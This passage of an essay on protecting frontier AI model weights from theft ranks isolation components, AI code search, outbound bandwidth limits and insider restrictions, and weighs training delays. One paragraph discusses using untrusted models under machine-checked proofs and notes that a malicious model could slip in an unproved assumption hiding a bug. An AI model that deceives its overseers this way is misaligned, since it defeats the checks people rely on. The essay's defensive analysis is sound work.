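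An isolation component is a small program that controls what can pass between the machines that hold the model weights and everything else. It comes first because it can stop a theft however the intruder got in. In an invented example, the yearly chance of theft is 2% through the laboratory's own code, 4% through outside software, and 4% through stolen passwords and employees, or about 10% in all. Removing every flaw from the laboratory's own code would lower the total to about 8%, while a barrier that stops four out of five thefts, whatever the route, would lower it to 2%. Such a barrier reduces the risk more unless the laboratory's own code accounts for more than four fifths of it.

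The component is small and rarely changes, so it is a good candidate for a proof. The xv6 work suggests that AI agents could write most of the proof within a few months. But the proof is of little use if the weights can leave by another path, so the laboratory may first have to rearrange its network. If its researchers won't accept that, searching the code is the best option.

The laboratory's second priority is to search its own code for flaws with AI. Attackers usually don't have this code, so they would never have found many of the flaws that the laboratory repairs. Repairing them is still worthwhile, because the laboratory can do so without publishing anything that helps attackers. The search ranks below the proof because no one has shown that AI finds nearly every flaw, and a state could attack through the ones it misses. But the search produces results within days, so a laboratory that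 expects an attack this month should do it first.

Chatbots accept images and documents from strangers, and agents read whatever they find on the web, so a laboratory has many exposed parsers. Translating a 50,000-line parser would cost about $15,500 in model fees at the rate Bun paid, although testing it could cost more. Rewriting parsers ranks third because it removes only one class of flaw and the laboratory can often sandbox the old parser in the meantime.

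Helping open-source projects ranks fourth only because the ranking is based on the laboratory's own safety. It would rank first if the aim were to reduce harm to everyone, since so many others run the same software. The help should include both tested fixes and money for the maintainers, who were already struggling to keep up with Project Glasswing's reports.

An exploit generator ranks last because a laboratory can usually confirm a flaw with a simple test case, as Mozilla does. The laboratory would also have to protect the generator from theft. Its best uses are checking that a fix works and deciding which of many flaws to fix first. It would rank higher if attackers could already download an equally capable one, since a leak would then do little extra damage.

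### Limiting what can leave

A laboratory can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Such a limit gives attackers nothing they can use, and it works because weights are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that an employee could memorize an idea or pass it on in conversation, but could not do so with terabytes of weights.

Copying 1 terabyte takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second and less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second. If the monitoring team has a 20% chance each day of noticing the transfer, it would catch the slow copy about 92% of the time and the fast one less than 3% of the time.

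Legitimate text needs far less capacity. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so a 1-megabyte-per-second link could carry more than 300 answers a second. Images and video need much more, as do researchers moving models between data centers. RAND recommended physical limits on bandwidth in 2024, and Anthropic announced early controls on outbound bandwidth in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

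A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Storing each number in a quarter of the space would cut 11.6 days to about three. A thief can also send the weights over several links at once, so the limit should apply to the total data leaving the building. The limit would not protect research secrets, because a description of a new training method might take up only a few kilobytes. It also would not stop an intruder from using the model on the laboratory's own computers, or someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

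### Work that a machine can check

AI tends to improve fastest at tasks where a program can check the result. During training, a developer can let the model make many attempts and reward the ones that pass. The same check helps when people use the model. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which the program can identify. Without a check, a person would have to look through 60 answers to find the roughly three correct ones.

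Many defensive tasks have useful checks, though all of them miss something:

| Task | Automatic check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding memory errors | A test case crashes the program | Errors that don't cause a crash |
| Translating a parser | The old tests pass on the new version | Behavior that nobody tested |
| Proving a component | A proof checker accepts every step | Mistakes in the specification |
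| Repairing a flaw | The test case stops working and all other tests pass | Other ways to trigger the flaw |
| Restricting access to weights | A program lists every account that can read them | Account holders who are dishonest |

It is often easy to check whether an attack has succeeded, too. Running an exploit shows whether it works, and AISI's test gave the models a definite secret to recover. A laboratory can therefore use ease of checking to identify where AI can do a lot of work, but not which side that work will help. Producing proofs is a good use of AI because a finished proof gives attackers almost nothing.

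Other security work has no obvious check. No program can determine whether a supplier is trustworthy or whether a specification includes everything its users care about. Intruder detection can be partly checked. A laboratory can let agents attack a copy of its network, record what they did, and score a detector on how much it noticed. The score is useful only if real intruders behave like the agents.

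Automatic checks also let a laboratory use models it doesn't fully trust. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith hopes to make good use of a "sweet spot" in which models can contribute a lot to safety but can't yet overpower people. Hardening a laboratory seems a good task for this period, because a proof checker will reject a false step whether the model made a mistake or was trying to deceive. People would still have to review the specification and the assumptions. One of the agents that verified xv6 added an unproved assumption that hid a bug, and a malicious model could do the same on purpose.

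### Insiders, hardware and suppliers

Many security experts would object that a laboratory's code isn't its main weakness. RAND sorts 38 kinds of attack into nine groups, and several of those groups don't require a flaw in the laboratory's software. Attackers can, for example, steal credentials, enter the building, compromise a supplier or recruit an employee. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on more than 100 interviews with former state hackers, laboratory staff, data center builders and others, and reports severe weaknesses in the security and management of frontier AI.

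The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that existing standards don't do enough to protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training. Laboratories keep them as backups, but a thief who copies one has a copy of the model. Monitoring tools that work in an office may also fail to keep up with the traffic in a training cluster.

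The objection is right about insiders. If 1,000 people can read the weights and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing them or letting someone else do so, the chance of a theft is about 9.5% a year. Reducing the number of people to 50 cuts it to 0.5%, an improvement few bug-finders could match. RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access and keeping fewer copies, and notes that most work with a model doesn't require free access to its weights. AI can help build the restricted interfaces, but managers have to decide who loses access.

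A proof about an isolation component assumes that the processor works as described, which a laboratory can't easily check for chips made by another company. RAND recommends confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, but the laboratory then has to trust the chip's designer.

So the objection counts heavily against spending everything on bug-finding, but less against isolation and outbound limits, which can stop a theft even if the intruder came in through a supplier or with an employee's password. In the earlier example, suppose half of the 4% risk from passwords and employees comes from people who can get around the barrier. The total risk would then fall from 10% to about 3.6%, which is worse than 2% but still much better than 8%.

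### Which to do first

Some people argue for securing the laboratories first because stolen weights would undermine other protections. They point out that staged access fails if a thief can run the model without its safeguards, and that there are few enough laboratories for a government to help them all. In a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach level 5 (IFP). *After Mythos* recommends that the National Security Agency help laboratories detect and analyze threats. The case for securing laboratories first is strongest for models far ahead of anything public, and much weaker for a model that will have a free equivalent in six months.

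Others would start with widely shared software. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025), another proposal for the Institute for Progress, would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030. At Bun's 31 cents a line, the model fees would be $31 million, less than a third of the usage credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. Most old projects have worse tests than Bun, so the full cost would be much higher, but the project still looks like good value. Hospitals and water utilities would benefit as well as laboratories, and the protection would last even if someone stole a model. Translation would not have prevented the TanStack attack, because TanStack's code was already in a memory-safe language and the attacker abused its release process. A program to secure shared software should therefore also pay for safer release systems.

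A third group wants to slow the spread of offensive capability so that defenders have more time. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get. Its options range from promoting wide access to low-risk tools, to letting only a few trusted defenders use the most dangerous ones.

Laboratories can also delay training to allow time for security improvements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if security and safety haven't improved enough by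 January.

Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers this delay a step in the right direction but far too small in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks that reducing the risks of AI to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. This objection is serious if the delay is meant to slow the whole field, but less so if it is meant as a security measure. Nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet, so waiting until the protection is ready helps even if competitors don't wait.

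*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other projects. If 100 people worked only on security for six weeks, they would do about 11.5 person-years of work, slightly more than the seL4 proof took.

The three priorities need different resources, so they compete less than they seem to. Isolation, outbound limits and restricted access depend mainly on a laboratory's own engineers and managers, and should be in place before it trains a model that a state would badly want to steal. Most of the spare AI capacity and money can go to shared software, where more people benefit. Delays and staged access are worthwhile only if that work happens in the meantime. Anthropic could make its own delay easier to judge by naming the security work it must finish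 before training starts, and letting the outside evaluators who already work inside the company confirm that it is done.
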